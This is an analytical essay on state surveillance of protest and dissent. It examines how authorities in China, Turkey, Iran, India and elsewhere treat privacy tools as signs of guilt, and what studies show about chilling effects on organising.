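The platform is apparently still running. C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026), a Washington research group's report on the data centres behind the region's surveillance, describes it as one of the systems that centralise and process data from checkpoints, Wi-Fi sensors and biometric records. The report lists signs of ethnic identity among the triggers. In 2020, the company that built the platform also won a 281 million yuan contract for a similar one in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, where many Hui Muslims live.

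The detailed list of evasions, however, comes from a version of the app published in November 2017. Since then, officials may have dropped the rule about front doors or added language models that read messages. C4ADS found that the chips specified for some local projects fall below the threshold for American export controls, so a government does not need the most advanced hardware to run such a system.

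### Marking people who look for privacy tools

Intelligence agencies that watch internet traffic abroad cannot send someone to every flagged household, as Xinjiang's police could. They have used interest in privacy tools mainly as a reason to look more closely at someone. In July 2014 the German broadcasters NDR and WDR published what they identified as source code from XKeyscore, the NSA's system for searching intercepted internet traffic. Some of its rules recorded the internet addresses of people who connected to the servers that give Tor users a list of relays. A student ran one of those servers, which was in Nuremberg.

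Another rule covered emails requesting the address of a bridge, one of Tor's unlisted servers. The code also marked people who searched for Tails, an operating system that sends all its traffic through Tor. A comment beside that rule linked Tails to extremists. The rule for visits to Tor's website excluded visitors from the United States and its closest intelligence partners.

These rules could match people who had only read about Tor as well as people who used it. A docker who looked it up once and decided it was too slow could have been marked. Well over a million people used Tor every day, so a match alone would have been almost no evidence that a person was organising anything. It could still be useful when combined with other information, such as a connection to a known target. The published code is good evidence that the agency considered an interest in privacy worth recording, but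 it does not show how many people the rules marked, whether an analyst ever looked at them, or whether the rules led the agency to anyone.

Governments that could not build a similar capability themselves can now buy one. In September 2025 Amnesty International, the research group InterSecLab, Justice For Myanmar and several news organisations published findings from more than 100,000 documents leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that had supplied filtering systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. The equipment sits inside internet providers' networks, where it recognises and blocks VPNs and other circumvention tools, much as China's national firewall does.

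The documents also describe software that, unlike blocking alone, can identify people. It connects traffic to individual subscribers, so an operator can look up who has been using a particular tool. A government can wait until someone becomes a suspect for another reason, then check whether he used a VPN last year and who else connected to the same server, rather than visit everyone on the list. The log would pose little risk to the six dockers as long as it also included thousands of football fans, but the risk would grow once the police had the oldest man's name.

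Like the NSA's rules, the leaked files mostly describe what the systems can do. They do not show how many people any of the four governments arrested using those systems.

### How an app became proof of membership in Turkey

Turkey went furthest in treating a means of concealment, the encrypted messenger ByLock, as proof of guilt. People could download ByLock from the main app stores in 2014, and it stopped operating in early 2016. That July, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow the government. The government blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States whose movement ran schools, newspapers and other organisations in Turkey. Gülen denied responsibility.

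Turkish intelligence had obtained data from ByLock's server in Lithuania and concluded that the movement had created the app for its own members. It pointed out that users could not find their friends on the app without already knowing their user names, and that many of the messages it had decrypted concerned the movement. Investigators then matched the data with internet providers' records to identify subscribers who had connected to the server.

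In 2017 Turkey's Court of Cassation, the highest court for criminal appeals, accepted that only members of the organisation had used the ByLock app. Technical proof that someone had joined the network and used it to communicate secretly could therefore establish membership of an armed terrorist organisation. Courts across the country followed this ruling, which rested on the inferences that people who connected to the app had used it, that users had ties to the movement, that people with ties were members, and that members knew of violent aims.

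The first inference was wrong in thousands of cases. In December 2017 the chief prosecutor in Ankara announced that the owners of 11,480 phone numbers had unknowingly connected to ByLock's server. They had installed other apps, including a music player and programs for Muslim prayer, whose code redirected their phones there. Lawyers and independent computer experts had uncovered the redirection. By then some of these people had lost their jobs or spent months in prison. The authorities eventually identified around 100,000 ByLock users, so the number wrongly listed equalled more than a tenth of that total.

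A perfect list of ByLock users would not have made the later inferences any more reliable. If 5,000 of the 100,000 users had known about the plan for a coup, and nobody else in Turkey had, users would have been several hundred times as likely as the average adult to have known. That is very strong evidence by the standards of police work. Yet 95% of users would have known nothing, so using ByLock could have been an excellent reason to investigate someone while still being a poor reason to convict them.

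### The Yalçınkaya judgment and its aftermath

In 2017 a court in Kayseri sentenced Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, to six years and three months in prison for membership of an armed terrorist organisation. The decisive evidence was his alleged use of ByLock. As supporting evidence, the court cited his account at a bank linked to the movement and his membership of a trade union and an association, both legal when he joined.

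Yalçınkaya took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, whose Grand Chamber ruled in his favour in September 2023. By eleven votes to six, the judges found that Turkey had violated the rule against punishment without law. Turkish law required proof that a member had knowledge and intent, but the Turkish courts had in effect presumed both from use of the ByLock app, which left defendants almost no way to clear themselves. The European Court also found the trial unfair, partly because Yalçınkaya never had a proper chance to challenge the ByLock data, and held that using his union membership as evidence violated his freedom of association.

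The judges accepted that ByLock was not an ordinary commercial messenger and that using it could suggest some kind of connection with the Gülen movement, but they objected to inferring a crime from that connection. Concealment can therefore still be a reason to investigate, as long as an investigation follows.

About 8,500 similar applications were pending before the European Court at the time, and it told Turkey to address the problem generally. Turkish courts have resisted. At Yalçınkaya's retrial in September 2024, a court in Kayseri convicted him again and imposed the same sentence. In July 2025 the European Court found the same violations in the cases of 239 more people. Haberler's *Yeneroğlu, AİHM'in ByLock kararlarında 947 başvurucuya ihlal tespitini değerlendirdi* (2026) reports three further rulings covering 947 applicants. Mustafa Yeneroğlu, an independent member of parliament,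 responded by calling for a law to allow retrials and urging Turkey's Constitutional Court to reconsider its position.

Lawyers are still arguing about how much these rulings require. Demirkazan (2026) discusses the narrow reading of the European Court's case law in *AİHM’nin ByLock İçtihadının Daraltıcı Okunması Üzerine*. The delay matters because someone sentenced to six years in 2017 may have served the whole sentence before any court agrees that using the app was not enough to convict them.

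### Supporting evidence in France and the United States

Prosecutors elsewhere have used concealment alongside other evidence. On 8 December 2020 French police arrested a group of left-wing activists, seven of whom later stood trial for terrorist conspiracy. One had fought with Kurdish forces in Syria against the Islamic State. The evidence included experiments with explosives, but investigators had not found a target or a date for an attack. In 2023 the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net published extracts from the case file in which investigators presented the use of Signal, Tor and Tails as a sign of clandestine behaviour.

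A Paris court convicted all seven defendants in December 2023. The longest sentence was five years, half of it suspended. Their use of encryption helped make up for the missing evidence of a plan, whereas in Turkey the use of ByLock had been enough to prove the case by itself. Encryption is weak evidence here because many left-wing activists encrypt their messages on principle, so the likelihood ratio within that group may be little above 1.

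The intelligence service had taken an interest in the former volunteer because of his time in Syria, so encryption did not lead the police to the group either. His precautions became evidence after he was already a suspect. Using them this way involved interpretation and a kind of identification, but not detection.

On the night of 4 July 2025, a group gathered outside the Prairieland immigration detention centre in Texas. Some of them set off fireworks and damaged property, and somebody shot and wounded a police officer. Federal charging documents describe planning in Signal chats and the use of Faraday bags, which block a phone's radio signals. Prosecutors presented these as part of the preparation for an attack, while supporters of the defendants described the event as a noise demonstration.

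The Faraday bag is more informative in this context, because journalists and privacy enthusiasts also own them but few of those people were outside that building that night. Even so, the bag is evidence only that someone wanted to avoid being tracked. A person who planned to shoot an officer would want that, and so would a person who planned to shout slogans and feared ending up on a list of demonstrators. A jury would need to know what was in the messages to tell them apart.

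### A heavier sentence for using a VPN in Russia

In Russia, a law that came into force in September 2025 made it an aggravating circumstance to commit a crime using a VPN or similar tool for reaching blocked resources, so courts can impose a heavier sentence. A companion measure introduced fines for deliberately searching for material on the government's list of extremist content, including with a VPN.

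The aggravating circumstance applies only after a conviction, so it gives police no reason to investigate or detain anyone and is not proof of guilt. It therefore does not depend on VPN use being rare or suspicious. Millions of Russians use VPNs to reach blocked social networks, which makes VPN use almost useless as a signal of organised resistance. The threat of a longer sentence may still deter people, because a docker who helps to plan an illegal strike must now consider that using a VPN could add to his sentence if the police catch him anyway.

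Such a law could also cause some unravelling if cautious people with nothing to hide give up their VPNs. But the effect could be small, since people who only want to watch videos have little to fear from the law.

### How many of the people flagged were organising anything?

No government discussed here has published a count from its searches for evasion. The closest figures available come from a search for forbidden files. Police in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, made residents install an app that compared the files on their phones with a list of about 50,000 that the authorities considered violent or terrorist. Human Rights Watch (2023) analysed leaked results from nine months in 2017 and 2018, which covered nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones. The app found matches on about 1,400 phones, or roughly one in 860. The table shows the kinds of matching files on these phones. Some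 phones held more than one kind, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Material on the flagged phones | Share of phones | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Violent or gruesome | 42% | 590 |
| Common Islamic religious material | 12% | 170 |
| Overtly political | 6% | 85 |
| Calls for violence | 4% | 55 |
| Unidentified | 48% | 670 |

Even if the search had been for people who possessed calls for violence, its confirmed precision would have been only 4%, though some of the unidentified files might raise that figure. The number of organisers is even harder to infer, because someone may keep a militant video out of curiosity, and people can organise a strike without one. The search also covered only the phones that people let the police see, so it would have missed files on a second phone kept at home.

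The authorities in Xinjiang may have achieved their aims despite low precision. Human Rights Watch concluded that gathering information to prevent real violence did not seem to be a central goal of the platform. If the aim was to frighten a whole population into obedience, detaining people who had organised nothing could serve it. The teacher who spoke to Kang watched attendance at her compound's compulsory flag-raising ceremony fall from 400 to little more than 100 as arrests continued. Arrests on that scale might also remove some real organisers whom nobody had detected.

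Police and court records, like the archives of older secret police forces, include organisers whose precautions gave them away but omit those whose precautions kept them unnoticed. Anyone who relied only on these records would therefore overestimate how often precautions such as switching off a phone attract suspicion.

Turkey provides a rare documented case of organisers who were not caught in this way. A Turkish official told Reuters in August 2016 that intelligence officers had used ByLock data to identify close to 40,000 suspected followers of Gülen, including 600 ranking military personnel, in an effort that began in 2015. If that is right, the government had already found the kind of hidden network that detection is meant to find, but the coup attempt still went ahead. Officers who took part coordinated that night in a group on WhatsApp, which millions of other Turks also had on their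 phones.

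## Uprisings under heavy surveillance since 2019

Unlike the Turkish officers, who planned their coup in secret, most people who joined the largest uprisings since 2019 learned where to gather from posts that the police could also read. The table compares five of these uprisings by outcome. Surveillance did not prevent any of them, but in some it helped the police find participants afterwards.

| Uprising | Outcome | Did police identify participants later? | What probably decided the outcome |
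|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Government fell | Some, while it lasted | The army would not fire on the crowds |
| Nepal, 2025 | Government fell | It fell too quickly | Anger at police shootings, and loss of control of the capital |
| China, 2022 | Covid controls ended, then detentions | Yes | Economic strain and a spreading virus, as well as protest |
| Hong Kong, 2019–2020 | Crushed | Yes | Mass arrests, the pandemic and a new security law |
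| Iran, 2026 | Crushed | Yes | Mass killing |

### Bangladesh and Nepal

Bangladesh had a national monitoring centre that could intercept calls and internet traffic. It was of little use against the students who protested in July 2024 about a quota for government jobs, because the students announced their marches and blockades in advance. They worked through a network of coordinators, and the police knew who the leading coordinators were. In late July detectives took six of them into custody and released a video in which the six called off the protests. Other coordinators replied that the six had spoken under duress, and the marches continued.

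The government also cut off the internet for several days and imposed a curfew. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people died, most of them shot by security forces. On the night of 4 August, army commanders decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. The prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled to India the next day as crowds converged on the capital.

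Nepal is a weaker test, since its government probably watched its citizens less closely than the others did. In September 2025 it blocked 26 social media platforms, and thousands of young people protested in Kathmandu on 8 September. Police shot 19 people dead that day. By the next evening crowds had set fire to parliament and the prime minister had resigned. Identifying people from footage can take weeks, but the government fell on the second day of protests. Protesters then used a chat server with more than 100,000 members, which any police officer could have joined, to debate who should lead the country.

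### China: health codes and blank paper

During the pandemic, phones in China displayed a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could stop the phone's owner from travelling or leaving home. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that some people went into quarantine because of false positives, without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In June 2022, officials in Henan turned bank depositors' codes red. Investigators counted 1,317 victims, and the authorities punished five officials. The red codes delayed the depositors' protest, but in July hundreds of them gathered outside a central bank building in the provincial capital, and the authorities soon announced that they would start repaying the smaller accounts.

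In November 2022, a fire killed ten people in Urumqi, which had been under lockdown for months. Vigils for them grew into protests in several cities, where people held up blank sheets of paper. The sheets contained no words for censorship software to detect, but they did not hide the protesters' identities. Over the following days, people who had been near the Beijing protests said that police had called them and knew their phones had been there. Officers also stopped pedestrians and searched their phones for VPNs and foreign messaging apps, treating evasion as a sign of possible involvement. It was a weak sign, since many young people in large Chinese cities had a VPN for other reasons.

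The government ended most Covid controls on 7 December, less than two weeks after the protests, while police were still detaining people who had taken part. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as the government tightening political control while relaxing administrative control. They argue that a system built to identify individuals had difficulty containing frustration shared by so many people. But the virus was already spreading despite the lockdowns, and the economy was suffering, so the protests may only have hastened a change that was coming anyway.

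### Hong Kong: precautions in a crowd

Hong Kong's protesters expected facial recognition and took unusually thorough precautions. They wore masks, hid behind umbrellas, pointed lasers at cameras, and bought train tickets with cash so that travel cards would not record their journeys. In crowds of hundreds of thousands, wearing a mask revealed little about a person. The government banned masks at protests in October 2019, which made hiding one's face an offence in itself, but many people wore them anyway.

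Arresting individual organisers did not help the Hong Kong police much. In June 2019 they arrested an administrator of a Telegram group with about 20,000 members, but the protests still grew. The government later withdrew the extradition bill that had started them.

The movement's street protests ended for other reasons. Police made more than 10,000 arrests, many of them on the spot, where officers did not need software to tell who was protesting. Pandemic rules then banned gatherings, and in June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law with sentences of up to life imprisonment. Most of the expansion in surveillance has come since then. According to Anna, the city plans to have 60,000 cameras within two years, and police will receive live pictures from some shopping centres.

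### Iran: cameras for headscarves

Iran's government tested much of its street surveillance on women who refused to wear the compulsory headscarf. Holistic Resilience's *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of “Surveillance and Interception” on Citizens* (2025) describes a shift from human patrols to cameras, phone metadata, identity databases and AI tools. Because the women broke the law in plain sight, the state had to identify and punish them rather than detect them, and there were too many to punish harshly. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, found that enforcement had shifted somewhat from mass detention to warnings by text message, usually with a fine. Many women still went uncovered.

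Researchers disagree about how much facial recognition Iran had. Holistic Resilience, a digital rights group, judged in December 2025 that Iran was not yet technically capable of full facial recognition. Three months later, Abdelilah and Métézeau (2026), in *Eyes of Iran*, published leaked contracts for FindFace, a Russian program that Iranian companies had secretly sold to security bodies since 2020. One contract covered live recognition on 200 cameras, far too few to watch a country of 90 million people. Another licensed the software to search recorded footage, which police can do after a protest using images from any camera or phone. Both accounts could be largely right. The contracts describe what the software was supposed to do but don't show how well it worked.

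Even without such software, a single recording could be enough to identify a protester. During the 2022 protests, a bank's camera filmed a man called Mansur handing out leaflets. He told Abdelilah and Métézeau that security forces obtained the footage and went to his 13-year-old daughter's school to arrest her.

### Iran: the uprising of January 2026

Protests over the cost of living began in Tehran's bazaar on 28 December 2025. Some participants soon received a text message saying that the authorities had noted their "presence at illegal gatherings". Researchers concluded that the government had most likely used phone location data, according to The Irish Times' *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters* (2026). The protests kept spreading after these warnings, and on 8 and 9 January huge crowds filled streets across the country.

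The government cut off the internet for about two weeks, and its forces shot into the crowds. Iran Human Rights, a group based in Norway, found that 91% of the victims whose date of death it could establish died on those two days. The victims came from 30 of Iran's 31 provinces, according to the same findings, reported in Gooya News' *سازمان حقوق بشر ایران فهرست بیش از ۴۲۰۰ کشتهٔ اعتراضات دی‌ماه* (2026), which republishes a Radio Farda article. The government had regained control by 19 January, according to the Wikipedia article *2026 Iran massacres*.

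Estimates of the dead range from about 3,000 to 40,000, partly because they use different standards of proof. The government put the total at 3,117 and published 2,986 names. Iran Human Rights had identified more than 4,200 people by September and called this a minimum. It also found 47 names in local official lists or state media that were missing from the president's list. HRANA, a Washington-based human rights organisation, had already published 7,007 names in February (AvaToday, *HRANA publishes the names of more than seven thousand people killed*, 2026).

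Higher death tolls are estimates rather than lists of names. A British Home Office briefing, *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026*, gives 12,000 to 20,000 for mid-January. It also cites a human rights news agency that had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January and was investigating another 17,091. Abdelilah and Métézeau cite early estimates of more than 30,000, and The Jerusalem Post's *Iranians testify about regime murders of loved ones in Jan. massacres* gives 35,000 to 40,000.

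The true death toll is probably higher than the number of names on any list. The shutdown severely hindered documentation, and the authorities pressed families to keep deaths quiet, according to the Kurdistan Human Rights Network (2026). Nobody can yet tell whether the toll is nearer 8,000 or 30,000.

### Did violence or surveillance save the Iranian government?

The evidence about 8 and 9 January supports Anastasopoulos and Lian's view that violence rather than technology saved the government. The cameras and text messages had not kept people at home, and soldiers can fire into a crowd without identifying anyone in it. Witnesses in Iran Human Rights' *Widespread Killing of Protesters in Isfahan* described forces shooting at everyone, even passers-by and shopkeepers.

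Surveillance may have mattered more in the following weeks, when the government had to keep the streets empty. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests* (2026) estimates that the authorities detained at least 40,000 people, although state media acknowledged only 3,000. The Irish Times describes interrogations based on facial recognition and phone data, and quotes a researcher who says officers can visit everyone on a long list "maybe a month later or two months later". The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, argues that records of internet traffic let the authorities reconstruct protest networks after a blackout.

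If two million people took part, 40,000 detentions would amount to 2% of them. Even this small share could deter many people if none of them knew who would be next. *Iran rounds up thousands in mass arrest campaign after crushing unrest* (Hafezi, 2026) cites sources who said the arrests were intended to have this effect. The government added to the fear with executions. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 29 between 18 March and the end of August in connection with recent protests.

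It is unclear how many of these arrests depended on software. Amnesty International reports that officers seized people at checkpoints, in workplaces and in hospitals, where a gunshot wound could identify someone as a protester. Ynet's *Iran’s crackdown continues* describes how agents took two sisters from their home at two in the morning, a week after they had protested. The agents could have found them through a camera, a phone record or a neighbour. Other Iranians told reporters that facial recognition or location data had wrongly placed them at protests.

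The arrests did not end protest altogether. Protests broke out again in western Iran on 16 February and at universities on 21 February. A week later Israel and the United States began bombing the country, so it is impossible to tell how long the deterrence would have lasted.

Surveillance could also have helped the government long before January. A crowd can overwhelm the police, but it cannot easily organise a long general strike or negotiate with army officers who are considering changing sides. Opposition groups that could do these things have had little chance to develop inside Iran. Surveillance may be one reason, though the government was imprisoning and executing its opponents decades before it had facial recognition. This is probably the best argument that Anastasopoulos and Lian underrate surveillance, but also the hardest to test, since it concerns organisations that never formed.

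In Iran, attempts to evade surveillance can also expose people without anyone having to interpret a suspicious pattern. In 2023 security researchers found fake VPN apps containing spyware that could record what users typed and copy their files. More recently, researchers found spyware in apps that claimed to provide Starlink, a satellite internet service. Someone who installs such an app to hide gives the attacker more information than a phone company could. However, this method catches only people who install the fake apps, and they may not be organisers.

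### Delhi: police stop protesters before they arrive

In June 2026 tens of thousands of Indian students began protesting in Delhi over a leaked medical entrance exam. Police set up four facial recognition units at the entrances and exits of the protest site, according to The Pioneer's *Delhi Police deploy facial recognition system at Jantar Mantar* (2026). They told the Supreme Court that they used the system only to find people with criminal records, and that it identified 2,873 of them between 20 and 26 July (Roy, *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*). But *India's CJP Protests Meet Internet Shutdowns and Pervasive Surveillance* (Sinha, 2026) describes earlier investigations, which found that police also kept a category of "rabble-rousers and miscreants", with images from previous demonstrations. Attending one protest could therefore make a person recognisable at the next.

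At least 25 of the 2,873 were in jail at the time, according to Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026). If the prison records are right, those matches were false. There were probably others, because a false match is much harder to notice if the person was free. If a tenth of the people in the database were in jail that week, and the software was equally likely to confuse a protester with anyone in it, it would have made about 250 false matches, or 9% of the total.

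Covering their faces did not always keep protesters from being identified. A student told Inzamam and Kar that police at a metro station were picking out protesters from footage by their bags or the style of their masks. An unusual mask can hide a face from software but make its wearer easier for a person to spot. During local internet shutdowns, other students used apps that pass messages directly between phones by Bluetooth.

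By October the police were acting earlier. *Guilty Until Proven Peaceful Under India's Preemptive Policing Crackdown* (Sinha, 2026) describes how they prepared for a demonstration on 10 October to demand the resignation of the chief election commissioner. Intelligence units monitored at least 200 public and semi-private groups on WhatsApp, Telegram and Instagram, and from these compiled lists of about 500 organisers and about 100 reporters. Officers phoned people, visited their homes, and took them off trains and arriving flights. Police detained more than 5,000 people. *Delhi police cannot use preventive laws to silence dissent* (Newslaundry, 2026) adds that police picked up journalists who were reporting and kept lawyers from helping detainees.

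This is the clearest case here of preventive repression based on digital surveillance. It is weaker evidence about facial recognition. Anna's newsletter cites Sinha's article for the claim that police used facial recognition to arrest people on their way to the rally, but Sinha traces the list of organisers to the chat groups. The case is also weak evidence about hiding, since anyone could join many of the groups. Detainees outnumbered the listed organisers by at least ten to one, so police must have stopped most of them because of where they seemed to be going. Some demonstrators reached the centre of Delhi anyway.

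The courts had not settled whether the surveillance was lawful. In July, Aishe Ghosh, a former student leader, asked the Delhi High Court to stop it at the protest site. Her lawyer argued that people keep their right to privacy in public places, while the government called filming a routine measure for public order (*Delhi HC Hears Arguments on Protest Surveillance, Right to Privacy*, 2026). On 28 July the judges suggested that she study police procedures and the data protection law, then file a new petition (Prasad, *Jantar Mantar Protests*, 2026). In August the Supreme Court agreed to hear a similar challenge from a member of parliament (The Pioneer, *SC agrees to hear plea on facial recognition at Jantar Mantar*, 2026). By then, police had admitted that they never assessed the system's effect on privacy.

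Like India, other democracies use such tools on protesters. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) uses Brazil, the United Kingdom, and Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories as its country examples for facial recognition. Anna reports that French police investigating looting during the unrest of October 2026 have used social media footage and street cameras to follow suspects, sometimes to their homes. The technical task is the same as in Iran, but a suspect in France can expect a lawyer and a trial.

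### Uprisings that never start

These cases share the selection problem that Dragu and Lupu warned about, since an uprising becomes known only if prevention fails. They show that surveillance does not always stop mass protest, but they cannot show how many protests it stops.

Selection can also distort which kinds of uprising researchers see. Suppose that 100 uprisings would occur without surveillance, half of them prepared by secret organisations and half spontaneous. If surveillance prevents 90% of the organised ones and 10% of the spontaneous ones, five organised and 45 spontaneous uprisings remain. Watching organisers would then seem pointless to an observer, because nine in ten uprisings would be spontaneous, even though surveillance had prevented half of all uprisings. Many recent uprisings have been loosely organised, but this could equally be because social media makes it easy to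 gather a crowd.

Failed calls to protest offer a partial remedy, because a public call leaves a record even if nobody comes. In February 2011 anonymous posts urged people in Chinese cities to gather for a "jasmine revolution" like Tunisia's. Police filled the meeting places and detained dozens of activists, and hardly anyone protested. Researchers could collect such calls and compare how many led to protests under different levels of surveillance, though they would still miss plans that nobody announced.

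It would also be hard to tell why a call had failed. When the bombing of Iran began in February 2026, US President Donald Trump urged Iranians to take over their government. The Revolutionary Guards, the government's ideological army, warned people by text message that they would treat any disruption as cooperation with the enemy. Some Iranians danced in the streets at the death of the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, but no uprising had followed by 3 March, when Abdelilah and Métézeau published their findings. Fear of identification might explain this, but so might the bombs, the memory of January, or reluctance to act at a foreign leader's request.

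### Crowds and organisations

A large leaderless crowd needs little secrecy. People have to know a time and a place, and the more widely that information spreads, the safer each of them is. If a crane kills a docker and 900 of his colleagues walk out the same afternoon, the police have no earlier meeting to discover. Surveillance can still make people afraid to join and help police identify them later. But as in Kuran's model, a sudden event can bring out people who did not intend to protest that morning.

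An organisation that has to last is more exposed. To keep a strike going for two months, the dockers would need a fund, a treasurer, a way to agree on terms and people to replace anyone the police arrest. Each of these creates lasting relationships and records. In Bangladesh, the students had enough coordinators for others to take over when detectives held six of them. After Hasina fled, they had representatives who could put forward the economist Muhammad Yunus to lead an interim government.

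Some organisations don't rely on secrecy for protection, and governments can suppress them without having to detect them. Hong Kong's unions and protest coalitions worked openly, so the authorities already knew who ran them. The government needed a new law and the willingness to use it, but it didn't need software to find its opponents. Opposition politicians held a public primary in July 2020, and the police arrested dozens of people for it the following January. Courts eventually convicted 45 of them. Several of the largest organisations, including the main independent union federation, dissolved in 2021.

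## Surveys and interviews on how people respond to being watched

Protest records and court files contain little about people who stayed at home because they feared the police would recognise them. Researchers have studied such decisions by interviewing activists, tracking what people read online, and running experiments that remind only some participants of surveillance. People respond in at least four ways, and each would affect how easily the police could find the six dockworkers.

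| Response | What an ordinary docker might do | Effect on the organisers' cover |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Stop going to the union's social evenings | Fewer innocent people around the organisers |
| Self-censorship | Stop criticising the port authority online | Organisers who keep quiet look normal, but those who speak stand out |
| Privacy tools | Install an encrypted messenger | More innocent people using the organisers' tools |
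| Anger | Complain more loudly | More critics for the police to sort through, and more possible recruits |

### Wikipedia readers after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how extensively the agency monitored the internet. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tested whether people then avoided reading about terrorism. The study covers 48 English Wikipedia articles on topics such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from January 2012 to August 2014.

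Average monthly views were about 19% lower after the disclosures. When Penney left out the article on Hamas, which attracted huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza, views of the other articles fell immediately by just under 25% and then kept declining, although they had been growing before the disclosures.

But English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15% of its traffic in the same month, which leaves a drop of about 10 percentage points to explain. Penney also compared the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles with articles about security agencies, a topic that should worry readers less. The terrorism articles lost 26% of their views and the security agency articles lost 19%. Correcting for the dependence of each month's traffic on the previous month's changed these figures to 25% and 7%. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have drawn extra readers to terrorism articles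 shortly before the disclosures, which would make the later drop look steeper.

The disclosures probably deterred some readers, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Penney cites a similar study by Marthews and Tucker, which found a 5% fall in Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms. Readers switching to Tor would not explain the fall in Wikipedia views, because an article read through Tor would still have counted as a view.

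### Activists in Zimbabwe and Uganda

*‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* (Stevens, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews in Zimbabwe with 11 opposition politicians, journalists and activists, and one state security agent. *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) combines these 12 interviews with 32 from Uganda, so the two papers are not independent evidence about Zimbabwe.

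Interviewees in Uganda and Zimbabwe described censoring themselves. A Ugandan who used to speak bluntly on television now talks "in parables", partly because the station's owner was afraid. Some Zimbabweans send their opinions to a well-known activist to post, and the activist estimated that about a third of the account's tweets came from other people. This protects the senders, since the police see only an account they already know.

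Many of the activists' acquaintances withdrew from them. After one Zimbabwean activist was abducted, companies stopped working with the activist's group and people commented less on its posts. Such withdrawal can make organisers easier to find. The oldest docker had 200 contacts, five of whom were organisers. If half of the other 195 stopped ringing him because of his police file, the share of organisers among his contacts would rise from 2.5% to about 5%.

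Activists also changed how they organised. One stopped planning big demonstrations and now protests only with a few trusted friends. A Ugandan said people could not organise by phone because they assumed the government was listening. These precautions leave fewer records but limit how many people a movement can recruit. Other precautions may attract attention. One Zimbabwean frequently changed phone numbers, a habit that police in Xinjiang searched for.

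Encryption gave the Zimbabweans limited protection because informers joined their WhatsApp groups and took screenshots. According to Stevens and colleagues, using informers is often cheaper in Zimbabwe than technical surveillance. One woman discovered that her partner was a state agent when she saw him at a demonstration she had told him she would not attend.

The interviews show how fear affects organising but not how common each response is. They also cannot separate fear of surveillance from fear of torture and abduction, which several interviewees had experienced or witnessed.

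### Minority opinions and sensitive questions

Experiments can isolate the effect of surveillance by reminding randomly chosen participants of it. The communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded about half of a group of Americans that the NSA could monitor what they did online. She then showed the whole group an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State and asked how willing they were to express an opinion publicly. Elektor Magazine's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* gives the number of participants as 255, while Social Science Space (2016) gives 224.

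The reminder's effect depended on whether people thought others shared their views and whether they accepted surveillance as necessary, according to the study's abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2016) in *Mass Surveillance Silences Minority Opinions*. *Mass Surveillance Has a "Chilling Effect" on Online Expression* (Fisher, 2016) reports that people who believed they had "nothing to hide" held back minority opinions more than anyone else. An investigator who treated silence as a sign of guilt might therefore suspect some of the government's supporters.

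*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports a much larger experiment in Kazakhstan, where the government monitors the internet and had crushed mass protests in January 2022. In November 2023, the experiment surveyed 5,025 people online. Before answering, some read that the government might be able to see what they did online, some read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and the rest read neither message.

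The surveillance reminder reduced answers to sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. The reduction was 6.1 points among people who regularly followed foreign media and 0.9 points among everyone else. Karpa suggests that people who follow foreign media know better which subjects are dangerous. Promising encryption had no detectable effect.

These figures measure only how much one more reminder adds to the fear people already have. Kazakhs who constantly censor themselves would answer the same way with or without the reminder, and the most frightened may never have opened the survey. The total effect of surveillance on what people say could therefore be much larger than three points.

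### Informers and computers on Chinese campuses

Polish dissidents often wrote with anger about surveillance by informers. Xu (2023) tested whether people resent digital surveillance less than surveillance by informers in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*. In March 2019, 539 students at two Chinese universities read about an imaginary dispute in which a university moved students to worse rooms without a refund. Some then read that the university used student informers to find out who was protesting, some that it monitored students digitally, and some that it did not know who took part.

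The table shows the main results, which come from the 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading about surveillance. The changes are relative to students who read that the university did not know who was protesting.

| Outcome | Average | Informers | Digital surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in other students (0–10) | 6.1 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0–10) | 5.2 | −1.4 | No clear change |
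| Willingness to join an online complaint (1–4) | 2.3 | No clear change | −0.28 |
| Expected share of students taking part | 43.7% | −17.9 points | −15.8 points |

Digital surveillance deterred students without clearly making them think less of the university. Xu argues that people find it less offensive than informers because no person intrudes on their lives. But the description of informers stressed betrayal and personal gain, which may explain some of the difference. Approval of a university is also only a rough measure of anger.

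A further analysis suggested that surveillance discouraged students mainly by making them expect fewer others to join, not by reducing their trust in one another. This fits Kuran's model, in which people wait until enough others have acted. A docker who does not fear cameras may still stay at work because he thinks his colleagues fear them.

### How the public's habits change the organisers' cover

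The measured effects alone are too small to expose the dockers. Suppose 12,000 people in their city use the same encrypted messenger and six of them, or one in 2,000, are organisers. If a quarter of the other users gave it up, roughly the initial drop that Penney found for Wikipedia articles, organisers would make up one in 1,500. More than 98% of the others would have to leave to reduce the police's list to 200 people. If fear of surveillance instead doubled the number of users, one in 4,000 would be an organiser.

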